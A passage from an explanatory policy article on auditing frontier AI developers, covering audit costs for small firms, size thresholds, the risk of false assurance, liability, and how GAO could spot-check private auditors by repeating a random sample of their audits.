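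Audit costs matter most to small developers. A level 1 audit costing $600,000 would take 0.12 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but 12 per cent at one earning $5 million. Nearly all the proposals exempt small companies for this reason. In June Anthropic suggested covering only developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

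The exemptions address the complaint about fees but only partly address the objection from Amuse on X, which is more about delay. A new company that grew past a threshold might wait months for one of the few qualified assessors and then learn little about why it had failed. Legislators could require assessors to meet deadlines and give written reasons, but deadlines are hard to meet with too few assessors.

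Size thresholds may also one day miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic expects the computing power needed to build such a model to fall, and proposes eventually moving to thresholds based on what a model can do. A regulator would then need to test small companies' models to learn which ones the rules covered.

The most serious objection is false assurance. A bad audit can be worse than none, because customers may be less careful with a certified model than with one they know nobody has checked. Financial auditors approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001, and Boeing's 737 MAX passed a certification process that left much of the checking to Boeing. Brundage and colleagues cite both cases as warnings, and note that the public often expects an audit to rule out fraud when the auditors have promised much less.

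One proposal is to print the level of assurance and its limits on every audit report, which should help insurers and large customers more than ordinary users. An audit may also reduce a company's legal exposure. Brundage and colleagues list among the benefits of audits that they can help businesses show they took reasonable care. Amodei argues that obeying an AI law should not by itself protect a company from liability. The two views are compatible if courts treat an audit as evidence and still ask what the company knew that its auditors did not.

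### What a public auditor could add

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private bodies. They argue that governments adapt slowly and struggle to keep experts, and they do not want one institution to control all oversight of AI. A public auditor could still check the private ones. The FRONTIER Act would give GAO part of that job by requiring it to examine the market for assessors every year, including their capacity, independence and any barriers to entry.

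GAO would start with good access to the Commerce Department's files on why the department licensed one verifier and rejected another. The verifiers' working papers would be harder to get, because they belong to private firms. Congress could solve this by making every licence conditional on opening those papers to GAO.

With the papers, GAO could do what the technical agency did in Gujarat and repeat a random sample of the work. Suppose private auditors completed 60 audits in a year, six of them wrongly favourable, and GAO repeated 12 chosen at random. It would have about a three in four chance of picking at least one of the six. If it recognised the mistake, it could publish it and refer the auditor to the department that issued its licence. The prospect of a repeat might also make auditors more careful.

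Repeating an AI audit is harder than repeating a pollution reading. Companies alter or retire models within months, so the law would have to require them to keep a secure copy of each audited version, with its settings and logs. GAO would also need staff who could run the tests, but it is losing positions. It could hire specialists by contract, though many would already work for the verifiers under review.

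Some useful checks would need no access to models. GAO could publish how many licensed verifiers exist, how long developers wait for one, what share of each verifier's income comes from its largest client, and how often each verifier has reported a serious failure.
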